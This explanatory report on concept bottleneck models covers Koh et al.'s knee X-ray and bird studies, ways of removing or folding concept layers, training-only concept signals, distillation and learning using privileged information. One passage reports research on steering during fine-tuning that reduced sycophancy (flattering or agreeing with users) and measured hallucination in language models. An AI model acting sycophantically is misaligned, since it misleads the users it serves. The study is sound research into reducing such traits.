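# Concept bottlenecks used in training and removed at inference

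## What is a concept bottleneck, and what does it mean to use one only in training?

A concept bottleneck is a layer in a neural network whose units represent properties that people can name. All the information used for the output has to pass through this layer. Researchers usually keep it after training so that, while the model runs, a person can see which properties it has detected and correct mistakes. But a developer can also use concepts only to shape the model during training, then remove them before anyone uses the model.

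Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and tested it on two tasks, one of which was grading knee osteoarthritis from X-rays. Their model first estimates ten clinical findings, then computes a severity grade from 0 to 3 using those ten numbers alone, whereas an ordinary network predicts the grade directly from pixels. The findings, which radiologists also use for grading, are bone spurs and hardened bone on the thigh bone and shin bone, and narrowing of the joint space, each scored separately for the inner and outer sides of the knee. The dataset held about 36,000 observations of knees, with radiologists' scores for both the findings and the grade, and they trained on about 21,000 of these.

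Each finding is a concept, a property that people can name and that an input can have to some degree. A concept activation is the number that the model assigns to a concept for a given input, and the concept layer is the layer that holds these numbers. The data came with eighteen candidate findings besides the grade, but Koh and colleagues dropped eight because they were absent from at least 95% of the training images. The network could not learn such rare findings well, and including them made its predicted grades less accurate.

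In symbols, the model is two functions in a row. If $x$ is the image and $k$ the number of concepts, then

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}) = f(g(x)),$$

where $g$ turns the image into $k$ concept activations and $f$ turns those into a grade. In the knee model $k$ is 10, $g$ is a fairly large image network and $f$ is a small one with three layers. Nothing reaches $f$ except the ten numbers.

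That restriction assumes that once the concepts are known, the input holds no further information about the right answer. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) write this as $y \perp x \mid c$ in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 works on these models. Real concept lists are rarely that complete. When a list omits something relevant, either the model loses that information and becomes less accurate, or the concept activations carry it under a name that does not describe it. The second outcome is usually called leakage.

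### Three ways to train it

Training adjusts a network's weights, the stored numbers that determine how each unit responds to its inputs. Activations are the temporary values that units produce as the network processes an input, and they change with each new input. Inference means running the trained network on new inputs with its weights fixed.

Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. A concept bottleneck has two kinds of loss: $L_Y$ for the error in the grade and $L_{C_j}$ for the error in the $j$-th concept. Each training example $i$ consists of an image $x^{(i)}$, the radiologists' concept scores $c^{(i)}$ and their grade $y^{(i)}$. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining the losses.

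- **Independent.** Train the two functions separately, each on the radiologists' own scores:

$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}),\, y^{(i)}\big).$$

- **Sequential.** Train $g$ exactly as above, freeze it, and then train $f$ on the concept activations that $g$ really produces, errors included:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat{g}(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big).$$

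- **Joint.** Train both at once on a weighted sum:

$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big].$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much a concept error counts in training relative to an error in the grade. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the concept labels stop mattering and the joint model becomes an ordinary network. The joint model approaches the sequential one as $\lambda$ approaches infinity. Koh and colleagues chose $\lambda = 1$ for the knee task and $\lambda = 0.01$ for their other task, identifying 200 bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour.

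The joint version matters most for this report because it trains $g$ on the grade and the concept labels at the same time, while the independent and sequential versions train $g$ only on the concept labels. In the joint version, the concept labels can therefore change how the network learns its main task, even if a developer later removes the concept outputs.

### Changing one concept by hand

The reason for putting up with the restriction is that people can intervene. An intervention here means overwriting one concept activation and running $f$ again:

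$$\hat{y}' = f(\hat{c}_1, \dots, c_j, \dots, \hat{c}_k).$$

Suppose a radiologist notices that what the model scored as a bone spur is a flaw in the image. She sets that activation to zero, leaves the image and the other nine activations unchanged, and gets a new grade. Knab and colleagues give an example with photographs of rooms, in which a model wrongly gives "bed" an activation of 0.8, a user sets it to 0.0, and the output changes from "bedroom" to "living room". If $f$ is a weighted sum, the effect is easy to calculate in advance, since changing concept $j$ by $\delta$ changes the output by $w_j\delta$, where $w_j$ is that concept's weight.

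Koh and colleagues measured how much this helps by replacing the model's concept activations with the radiologists' scores, starting with the concepts that had helped most on separate validation data. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error in the grade (the root-mean-square error) from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, which makes sense because its $f$ had learned from radiologists' scores. Without corrections, it did slightly worse than the other two models.

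In one of their controls, they trained a joint knee model with $\lambda$ at only 0.01, so training optimized almost entirely for the grade. The model's concept activations drifted away from the radiologists' scores, and replacing them with the correct scores made the predicted grades slightly worse. The units still had the right names, but $f$ had learned to use them for something a little different, so a unit's label is not enough to show what the unit does.

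An intervention shows how the model's output depends on its own estimate of a concept, but not what causes changes in the knee. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may predict arthritis well without causing it. A model could reasonably rely on swelling, and correcting its estimate of swelling could make the predicted grade more accurate, although reducing the swelling itself would not improve the arthritis.

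### Concepts inside a language model

Most language models have no concept layer, so people who want to work with concepts in them need other tools. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each position in the text, it computes a long list of numbers called the hidden state, which summarises the token and its context, and updates it layer by layer. At the last layer, the model scores each possible next token $y$ by taking the product $h^\top W_y$ of the hidden state $h$ and a stored vector $W_y$ for that token. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then changes the same weights in a much shorter round of training on chosen examples.

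Many concepts correspond roughly to directions in this space of numbers. In word vectors, for example, the step from "king" to "queen" is close to the step from "man" to "woman", so there is something like a direction for gender. Been Kim and colleagues described a general method for finding such directions in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). To find the direction for "striped" in an image network, you collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, record the activations at one layer for both, and fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The vector perpendicular to the separating plane is the concept direction, $v$.

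People use a direction in two ways. They can read it by computing $v^\top h$, which estimates how strongly the concept is present, or push along it (often called steering) by replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ for some strength $\alpha$. The best-known demonstration of steering used a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Turning it up made the model write more about the bridge.

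How far this picture holds depends on the concept and on how one defines it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) collects cases for and against it. Some language models represent the days of the week as a circle, which no single direction captures. In a small model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers told black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the classifiers were trained to tell "my stone" from "your stone" instead, so the model did represent the board linearly, but by whose stone it was rather than by color.

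A probe, like those in the Othello study, is a small classifier that reads a concept from activations. Probes are common and take little compute, but they have two known weaknesses. The first is that a probe may memorise which words go with which labels instead of picking up the concept. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, handle this by training a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its score. The second weakness is harder to fix. A successful probe shows that the information is in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Testing this requires changing the activations, for instance by removing the direction the probe found, and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

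Training on concepts seems to make them easier to read from a network's activations. Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes to an ordinary knee network, trained without concept labels, and found an average concept error of 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for the activations in the bottleneck models. For bird attributes, the error rates were 9% for the ordinary network and 3% for the bottleneck models.

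### What has to be absent at inference

"Only used in training" can mean several things, and people mix them up easily.

In the weakest sense, "only in training" applies to the concept *labels*, which every concept bottleneck can do without at inference. Radiologists score the findings for the training images, and afterwards the model estimates the findings itself. The bottleneck remains in place, because the model still computes the ten concept activations for each new X-ray and the grade still depends on them.

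Many developers also want the concept layer at inference, because its purpose is to let people read the model's concepts and intervene on them. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* shows that language models can be built this way too. Its model, Steerling-8B, keeps its concepts in the path to the output.

In training-only concept supervision, concept labels or activations shape the model's weights during training, and the layer or signal that carried them is then removed. The deployed model therefore has no concept activations to read or set.

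The simplest arrangement of this kind is a concept head, a small output beside the main path. Koh and colleagues trained one as a baseline. Their network predicted the grade, and an extra loss pushed its last layer to be predictive of the concepts as well. The information flows $c \leftarrow x \rightarrow y$, so changing the predicted concepts has no effect on the predicted grade. This makes a concept head useless for interventions, but it also means that removing the head leaves the main output exactly the same. A full bottleneck is harder to remove, because deleting the layer leaves $f$ with no input. In between are models with a side channel, a path that carries information from the input to the output around the concept layer. These models can still produce an output without the concepts, though not necessarily a good one.

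A training-only signal can also be a direction added to a model's hidden states, rather than a layer. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested this with concept directions for traits such as sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with users. They fine-tuned language models on examples that show the trait, and throughout the fine-tuning they added the trait's direction to the hidden states at one layer. The idea is that the added direction already supplies the trait, so training changes the weights less to produce it. They then removed the direction and tested the model without it. Ordinary steering at inference instead subtracts the direction every time the model produces text, and leaves the weights unchanged.

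Steering the model with an added trait direction during training had an effect that lasted after the steering was removed. Fine-tuning without the added direction produced models that showed the trait at rates of 89% or more. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the strongest steering reduced sycophancy to about 28%, but hallucination (making things up) remained at about 95% under the same treatment. These results come from single training runs, and the method is only a relative of a concept bottleneck, since most of the information in the hidden state never passes through the trait direction. Still, Tang and colleagues tested the model without steering, so any difference the steering made had to be in the weights.

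One question about any such method is what remains in the weights. The natural test is to compare the model with one trained in the same way on the same data but without the concept signal. The comparison has to cover more than the trained task, because developers would most like to know about unseen behaviours, which neither the training examples nor the concept labels covered. Nobody appears to have run the most direct experiment, which would be to train a language model through a full concept bottleneck, remove the bottleneck and then test unseen behaviours. The available evidence comes from similar methods, like the two above, and a result from one may not hold for another.

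Removing the concept layer also limits what others can check. With the knee model, a sceptical radiologist can change the bone-spur activation and see how the grade changes. An auditor who receives a model after the concept layer has been removed cannot run that test. She can fit new probes and look for directions, but she then has to establish for herself that the model uses what she finds. The developer's statement that the model was once trained on those concepts is not enough to show this.

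## What exactly is removed, and does the model still work without it?

Removing the concepts from a trained model can be trivial or can require retraining it, depending on where the concepts were during training. There are four main arrangements.

| Where the concepts are in training | What the developer takes away | What happens to the output |
|---|---|---|
| In a head beside the main path | The head | Nothing |
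| In a layer on the main path | The layer, or only its readable form | It breaks, unless the developer folds the layer into the next one or trains again |
| In true concept values given to the later layers | The true values | It depends on what replaces them |
| In a temporary change to the activations | The change | It shifts, often on purpose |

### A concept head beside the main path

Call the hidden state $h$, the part that computes the main output $f$, and the concept head $q$. Training minimises

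$$L_Y\big(f(h), y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(q_j(h), c_j\big).$$

Deleting $q$ doesn't change any predictions, because $f$ takes no input from it. Any effect of the concept labels is in the weights that compute $h$, which were trained with both losses.

The baseline with a concept head that Koh and colleagues trained, which they call the multitask model, is an early case. They compared it with five other models on test data:

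| Model | X-ray grade, typical error | Birds, share misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.240 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.243 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.199 |
| Standard (same narrow layer, no concept labels) | 0.441 | 0.175 |
| Standard without the narrow layer | 0.443 | 0.173 |
| Multitask (concept head) | 0.425 | 0.162 |

On birds, forcing every prediction through the concepts lowered accuracy, while predicting the concepts as a side task improved it. The multitask model made about 13 fewer mistakes per thousand photographs than the standard model, a difference larger than the variation between training runs. On X-rays it also beat the standard model, though the joint bottleneck did at least as well. These comparisons call for some caution because Koh and colleagues tried several weights for the multitask model's concept loss, and the standard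 model has no such setting to tune. Nobody can intervene on the multitask model, but this doesn't matter to a developer who plans to remove the concepts anyway.

Adding a concept head after a network has learned its task may help less. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned trained networks with a concept head on a smaller set of labelled examples. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). On synthetic data, AUROC for predicting the concepts rose from 0.716 to 0.784, but AUROC on the main task barely changed, from 0.686 to 0.687. On chest X-rays, main-task AUROC went from 0.789 to 0.785. The two studies differ in their data and in how many labels they used, so the timing of the head is only one possible explanation for the different results.

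### A concept layer in the main path

Here removal depends on whether the layer is linear. Suppose a matrix $C$ reads the concept activations from $h$, and a matrix $E$ writes them back into a vector for the next layer:

$$h' = E\,C\,h.$$

If the next layer multiplies by weights $W$, then

$$W h' = W(E\,C\,h) = (W E\,C)\,h = M h.$$

A developer can compute $M$ once, store it in place of $W$, and discard $C$ and $E$. For example, take a single concept with $C = (1,0,0)$, $E = (0,0,3)^\top$ and $h = (2,1,0)^\top$. The concept activation is $Ch = 2$, and the layer passes on $h' = (0,0,6)^\top$. With $W = (1,1,1)$, the output is 6. Folding gives $M = (3,0,0)$, so $Mh$ is also 6, but the deployed model never computes the concept activation.

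The folded model gives the same output for every input, so the concepts have exactly as much influence as before. What has gone is the place where a person could read or change them. Nor can anyone work back from $M$ to the original concepts, because many different layers produce the same product. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$(E R^{-1})(R\,C) = E\,C,$$

so a layer whose units hold arbitrary mixtures of the concepts would fold into the same $M$. Deleting the layer without folding it is a different operation. In the example, the next layer would receive $(2,1,0)^\top$ and the output would be 3. The knee model would not run at all.

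Some concept bottlenecks are so easy to fold that the concepts make almost no difference to begin with. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) point out that many recent image models use one linear map from image features to concepts and another from concepts to the answer. When they replaced the sensible concepts with random strings of letters, and then with terms from Roman law, the linear models still classified more than 85% of images correctly on a dataset with 100 kinds of object. A likely reason is that the random set had 2,500 strings while the image network supplied only 2,048 features, so the concept layer could pass on everything whatever its units were called.

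A nonlinear step changes this. Suppose the layer sets negative concept activations to zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$h' = E \max(0,\, C h).$$

For $h = (2,1,0)^\top$ the result is $(0,0,6)^\top$, as before. For $-h$ the concept activation is $-2$, which becomes 0, so the result is $(0,0,0)^\top$. But any matrix that sends $h$ to $(0,0,6)^\top$ must send $-h$ to $(0,0,-6)^\top$. No single matrix can reproduce the layer, so the developer cannot remove it by folding it into one.

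When Tapli and colleagues added a ReLU, switching to irrelevant concepts cost about 25 percentage points of accuracy. The position of the nonlinear step matters, though. Theirs sits inside the part that computes the concepts, and the classifier still multiplies the finished concept activations by a plain matrix. The whole model no longer collapses into one linear map, but the last step of the concept part and the classifier still do:

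$$W_f\big(W_2 \max(0, W_1 x)\big) = (W_f W_2)\max(0, W_1 x).$$

Whether a developer can fold a concept layer depends on what comes between the concept activations and the next weights. A nonlinear step earlier in the network does not prevent folding.

Both kinds of layer exist in language models. Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, put a linear one into a small model that turns sentences into vectors. It compares each hidden state of 384 numbers with 100 concepts taken from Wikipedia's categories, then rebuilds a hidden state from those 100 comparisons. If the rows of $M_C$ are the concept vectors, the layer computes $M_C^{\dagger} M_C h$, where $M_C^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse, the closest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has. A developer could store the product $P = M_C^{\dagger} M_C$ and discard the concept vectors. Any other 100 vectors that span the same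 space give the same $P$, so the named concepts would be gone although the function stayed. (In this kind of network each block also adds its input to its output, so $P$ has to remain as a matrix of its own.)

Their results also suggest how much the surrounding layers have to adapt. The rebuilt hidden state has lost information, so Bidusa and Markovitch retrained the layers after it to imitate the original model. With one general-purpose concept layer and a newly trained classifier on top, accuracy on news topics was 91.8%, against 91.6% for the original, but the two models gave the same answer only 95.6% of the time. On restaurant and shop reviews, accuracy fell from 90.8% to 87.7% when they kept the original classifier. These figures are for adding a concept layer, but deleting one would presumably require the same kind of retraining.

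In *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) built a language model whose concept path would be harder to remove. The concepts are features extracted automatically from a smaller model. At each position, the language model predicts which concepts matter, keeps the highest-scoring few, sets the rest to zero, and compresses the result into a vector. It inserts this vector into the sequence as an extra entry after the token's hidden state. Keeping only the top few concepts is a nonlinear step, so the path can't be folded into the model's other weights, and deleting it would remove every second entry that the later layers receive. The largest version, with 1.38 billion parameters, matched the performance of ordinary training with 21.5% fewer tokens. Tack and colleagues report that the gains depended on both predicting the concepts and inserting them. This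 suggests that removing the path after training could lose the gains, although a model trained without the insertion may behave differently from one that loses it later.

### With a side channel

If the original hidden state can also reach the next layer directly, the concept layer only adds something to it:

$$h' = h + E\,C\,h.$$

In the earlier example, the concept path adds $(0,0,6)^\top$ to $h = (2,1,0)^\top$, so the next layer receives $h' = (2,1,6)^\top$. Without the concept path, the next layer receives $(2,1,0)^\top$ again. The model still runs, because the vector has the right length, but with $W = (1,1,1)$ the output drops from 9 to 3. Training had fitted $W$ to inputs with a large third number, which is now zero.

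The developer could fold here too. Since $h' = (I + EC)h$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, the new weights are $W(I + EC) = (4,1,1)$ and the output stays at 9. "We removed the concept layer" could therefore describe either subtraction, which takes away what the concepts contributed, or folding, which keeps all of it.

A milder option is to replace the concept activation with its average over the training data. If that average were 1.5, the next layer would receive $(2,1,4.5)^\top$, which is closer to the inputs it received in training but carries no information about the concept in this input. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) does something similar to the side channel. It keeps the concepts, replaces the side channel's value with its distribution over the training set, and counts how often the prediction stays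 the same. Models trained only for accuracy scored low on this measure, so they depended heavily on the side channel, even when the task was adding two handwritten digits, which the concepts alone were enough to solve.

A model can need both paths, so the score does not show that the concept path in such models is unnecessary. Debot and Marra give an example with two yes-or-no concepts where the right answer is "yes" if exactly one of them holds. A linear output layer cannot compute this from the two concepts alone, but it can if the side channel carries combinations of them. The side channel can therefore carry concept information, and much of that information may remain in the model after the concept path is removed.

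*Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) gives more direct evidence that some models can do without accurate concepts. Rounding every concept activation to 0 or 1 made an ordinary bottleneck substantially less accurate at identifying birds, but hardly affected models with a side channel. When the concepts were irrelevant to the task, these models did no worse than a plain network, probably because training gave the concepts little weight. Rounding does far less damage than deletion. Still, the pattern is awkward, because the concept path is easiest to remove where the output depended on it least.

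### Training a plain model instead

When a developer cannot fold a concept layer or accept the effects of subtracting it, the remaining option is more training. In one version, the developer deletes the layer, connects the parts on either side, and continues training on the main task. The earlier weights start this training at values that the concept labels helped to set, but no constraint keeps them at those values.

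The other version is distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of the old one (the teacher). If $t(x)$ and $s(x)$ are the scores that teacher and student give to the possible answers, a common loss is

$$\alpha\, L_Y\big(s(x), y\big) + \beta\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\Big(\sigma\big(t(x)/T\big)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(s(x)/T\big)\Big).$$

Here $\sigma$ turns scores into probabilities, and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The temperature $T$ flattens the probabilities so that the student also learns which wrong answers the teacher gave relatively high probability. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance fitting the true labels against imitating the teacher. A plain student never receives concept labels or activations, so the concepts can affect it only through the teacher's answers. There is therefore less reason to expect a lasting effect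 than when the developer keeps the original weights.

Tapli and colleagues measured distillation in the opposite direction, from a plain teacher to a bottleneck student. Distillation raised the student's accuracy on the 100-object dataset from 82.3% to 85.5%, while the teacher reached 91.3%. On a dataset of scenes, it closed 1.8 points of a gap of nearly 14. A plain student might do better because it has no bottleneck, but these results show that a student trained to imitate a model's answers may not match the model.

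A developer may also want to drop only some concepts and keep the layer. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) estimates the weights the model would have had if it had never trained on those concepts, without a full retraining. Setting the concepts' activations to zero in the finished model, by contrast, leaves all the other weights as they were, still influenced by training on those concepts.

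### True concept values during training

In the third arrangement, the later layers receive the correct concept values in training and something else afterwards. The independent bottleneck of Koh and colleagues is one example. The mismatch seems to have added little error, since the independent bottleneck's errors in the table above are close to those of the sequential bottleneck, which has no mismatch.

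The reverse mismatch arises when a user corrects the concepts of a model whose output head $f$ was trained only on estimated concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) addresses this by adding a loss that trains $f$ on true concepts as well as estimated ones.

Sometimes nothing informative replaces the true values. In one comparison, Laguna and colleagues appended the true concepts to a trained network's activations and fine-tuned the layers above, hiding randomly chosen concepts so that the network would learn to work without them. At test time they set all unknown concepts to 0.5. The fine-tuned network still worked, but it did no better than the original on either dataset. Its AUROC fell from 0.789 to 0.773 on chest X-rays and stayed at 0.996 on photographs of animals.

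Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, supply true values for a different reason, to prepare a model for users who correct it. Their model represents each concept by two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to how likely the concept is:

$$\hat{c}_i = \hat{p}_i\, c_i^{+} + (1 - \hat{p}_i)\, c_i^{-}.$$

Each training step replaces some of the probabilities $\hat{p}_i$ with the true values, as an expert would. It first corrects a random subset of the concepts, a quarter of them on average, and then a few more that a learned policy selects. The loss counts errors in the final answer both before and after these corrections, with more weight on those after.

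The simulated expert is removed at inference, and the policy can be too, since the answer does not depend on it, but the concept layer stays. Without any corrections, the best version identified 78.0% of birds, against 79.0% for the model it builds on, and reached 38.1% against 31.0% on a hard task with photographs of celebrities. With corrections to about a quarter of the concepts, accuracy rose by roughly ten points on both tasks. The older model had also received random corrections in training, so this comparison tests a better way of simulating help, not simulation itself. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also found more leakage in their model than in the alternatives, which may account for some of the improvement.

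Replacing the training values can also fail completely, as Bing and Shao (2026) found in *The Illusion of Control* with language models that write reviews. During training, an encoder reads a review and computes a code of 32 numbers for each of four attributes: sentiment, the writer's gender as labelled in the dataset, type of cuisine, and tense. Another component uses these codes to adjust a language model's hidden states while the model learns to reproduce the review. At deployment there is no review to encode, so when a user asks for, say, a positive review in the past tense, the developer has to construct the codes from those labels.

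The obvious method uses the classifiers trained to predict attributes from the code. Bing and Shao started with a rough code and adjusted it for 50 steps until the classifiers predicted the requested attributes. The classifiers' scores rose as intended, but the generated reviews matched the requested attributes only 41–47% of the time, compared with 42.5% for guessing. Much of the text consisted of repeated words or had nothing to do with reviews. The training measurements had not indicated a problem.

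A simpler method worked better on the same models. Bing and Shao fitted a small network to predict the average code for each combination of attributes. When training left out half of the 40 combinations, this method reached 56–70% on the missing ones across three models, compared with 48–53% for the first method.

The optimised codes appear to lower accuracy because they lie too far from the training codes. On a scale where the code of a real review lies about 1.0 from the centre of the training codes, the averaged codes lay at 0.5–0.6 and the optimised ones at 3.3–3.7. In one model, these distant codes made the adjustments to the hidden states about 40 times too large. Penalising the optimiser for moving far from the training codes raised accuracy to 57% in one model and 53% in another, which supports this explanation. The deployed models still contain the concept path, so the experiment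 tests replacing a signal rather than removing a layer. But the same problem could occur after any removal that gives later layers values that didn't occur in training.

### Temporary changes to activations

In the last arrangement there is no extra component to delete, and the developer only stops altering the activations when training ends. If the change adds a concept direction $v$ with strength $\alpha$, training fits the next weights to $W(h + \alpha v)$. The deployed model computes

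$$W h = W(h + \alpha v) - \alpha W v,$$

so stopping shifts the next layer's result by $-\alpha W v$. In the side-channel example such a shift was damage. In the steering method that Tang and colleagues tested, it is the purpose.

Laguna and colleagues use temporary changes for something else, to make an existing network respond properly when people correct its concepts. They split the network into a lower part, which computes activations $z$, and an upper part $g$, which computes the answer. A probe $q$ learns to read the concepts from $z$. Given corrected concepts $c'$, they search for new activations that agree with the correction and stay close to the old ones:

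$$z' = \arg\min_{\tilde z}\; \lambda\, L_C\big(q(\tilde z), c'\big) + d(z, \tilde z),$$

where $d$ is a distance. They then fine-tune $g$ to give the right answer from $z'$, leaving the lower part and the probe as they were. Anyone who wants to intervene later still needs the probe. Anyone who only wants answers can discard it and run the network as before, with the same architecture and the same activations up to $g$.

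Even with no interventions at test time, the fine-tuned network did better than the original on chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.808, against 0.789, and its probabilities were more accurate. Extra training data does not seem to explain this, because Laguna and colleagues also fine-tuned versions on the same data with a concept head or appended concepts, and these scored 0.785 and 0.773. On a standard set of small photographs the score fell from 0.879 to 0.873, and on the animal photographs it did not change. But on the X-rays the edited activations had a lasting, measurable effect, and since the lower part of the network was frozen, that effect was entirely in the weights of $g$.

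## Why does a discarded signal change the model at all?

In Laguna and colleagues' X-ray experiment, the lasting effect was in the upper layers, but a concept head mainly affects the lower layers. These layers, called the encoder, compute the hidden state $h$, which both the main output $f$ and the concept head $q$ take as input.

Write $\theta$ for the encoder's weights. Training repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss, a list of how fast the loss rises with each weight, and moves the weights a small step $\eta$ the opposite way. With a concept head, each step on the encoder is

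$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,(g_Y + \lambda\, g_C),$$

where $g_Y$ is the gradient of the task loss and $g_C$ the gradient of the concept loss, which reaches the encoder by passing back through $q$. After $T$ steps the encoder's weights are

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \eta \sum_{t} \big(g_Y^{(t)} + \lambda\, g_C^{(t)}\big).$$

Deleting $q$ at that point leaves every term of the sum in place. The concept loss does not depend on the weights of $f$, so it adds no term to their updates. It affects them only by changing $h$.

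The concept term can either lower or raise the task loss. To a first approximation, its part of one training step changes the task loss by $-\eta\lambda\, g_Y \cdot g_C$. If $g_Y = (2,1)$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, a concept gradient of $(1,1)$ lowers the task loss by a further 0.15, whereas $(-1,1)$ raises it by 0.05. Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, proves a related result for simple linear tasks. At the start of training, the gradients for two positively correlated labels have a positive dot product after correcting for correlations among the inputs.

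Learning the training examples faster does not by itself make a model better on new ones. The best-developed theory of why a signal used only in training might help on new examples comes from outside the research on concepts.

### Learning using privileged information

Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist proposed a framework in 2009 for training with information that will be missing later. *Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether the tissue in a biopsy image is cancerous. The classifier also has an oncologist's written report on each image, but only during training. Concept labels are likewise available during training and missing at inference.

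Vapnik and Vashist worked with support vector machines, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. Training looks for a boundary that leaves every example at least a fixed margin on its own side. Real data seldom allow this, so example $i$ may fall short by an amount $\xi_i$, its slack:

$$\min_{w,b,\xi}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w\cdot x_i + b) \ge 1-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i \ge 0.$$

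Here $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$, $w$ and $b$ define the boundary, and $C$ sets how heavily slack is penalized. With $n$ examples and $d$ features, training has to find $d+1$ numbers for the boundary and $n$ more for the slacks, although only the boundary is used afterwards. If the right slacks were already known, training would only have to find the boundary, and the gap between its error and the best possible error would shrink in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

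At $n = 10{,}000$, $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.01 and $1/n$ is 0.0001. Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert point out in *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information* (2014) that 100 examples at the fast rate achieve as much as 10,000 at the slow one. Both rates omit constants that depend on the problem, so these values describe how quickly the gap closes and are not error rates.

No teacher can state slacks as numbers, so Vapnik and Vashist's method, SVM+, estimates them from the privileged information $x_i^*$, as $\xi_i = w^*\cdot x_i^* + b^*$. An example with an estimated slack of 10 only has to satisfy $y_i(w\cdot x_i+b) \ge -9$, which barely constrains the boundary, while an example with a slack of 0 has to meet the full margin. The privileged information thus identifies examples that are not worth fitting closely, and the remaining examples have more influence on the boundary.

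The fast rate holds only when the privileged information predicts the slacks well and the rule that turns it into slacks is much simpler than the boundary. Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, add that the proof covers only a family of functions used in kernel methods. The $1/n$ rate is therefore at best an analogy for a concept head on a deep network.

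Sharmanska and colleagues tested SVM+ with concepts as the privileged information. They used 85 attributes of animals, such as colour and body parts, whose values an existing model had estimated from the images. They trained a classifier for each of 45 pairs of animals on 200 images, so SVM+ fitted 86 numbers in place of 200 separate slacks. It beat the ordinary support vector machine on 27 pairs. They also tested a variant that first trains a classifier on the attributes alone, then trains the image classifier with a larger required margin on examples that were easy for the attribute classifier. This variant beat the ordinary support vector machine on 32 pairs, but never by as much as two percentage points.

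### Distillation and shared encoders

Lopez-Paz and colleagues extended the idea to any kind of model with generalized distillation. Unlike in ordinary distillation, the teacher learns from the privileged information, while the student receives only the ordinary input.

Their argument for why this could work compares two bounds on the student's excess error. Let $|F_s|$ and $|F_t|$ measure how flexible the student and the teacher are. Learning alone, the student's bound is of order $|F_s|/\sqrt n + \varepsilon_s$, where $\varepsilon_s$ is the error that remains even with unlimited data. With a teacher that learns at the fast rate, it is of order

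$$\frac{|F_s| + |F_t|}{n^{\alpha}} + \varepsilon_l + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \tfrac12 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the teacher's own remaining error and $\varepsilon_l$ is what the student cannot imitate. The teacher helps if it is simple and accurate and if $\alpha$ exceeds ½. Lopez-Paz and colleagues think $\alpha$ usually does, because a set of probabilities carries more information than a single label. Provodin and colleagues call this requirement strong and hard to satisfy in general.

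Simulations show where the method works. Lopez-Paz and colleagues used 200 training examples with 50 features each, and varied what the teacher knew:

| Privileged information | Accuracy if also available at test time | Student alone | Student after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance from the true boundary (the labels are noisy) | 96% | 88% | 95% |
| The three features that matter | 98% | 89% | 97% |
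| The features without their noise | 90% | 68% | 70% |
| Three relevant features, different for each example | 96% | 55% | 56% |

In the first two rows, the teacher's information relates to a rule that the student can apply by itself. In the third, the noise is random, so the teacher's information about it doesn't help with the next noisy input. *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a 2026 review of self-distillation in language models, states the general principle that privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from its test-time input, and harmful if the student has to presuppose or memorise it. A concept like "bone spur" should be safe when the spur is visible in the X-ray, but a concept label based on a later blood test might not be.

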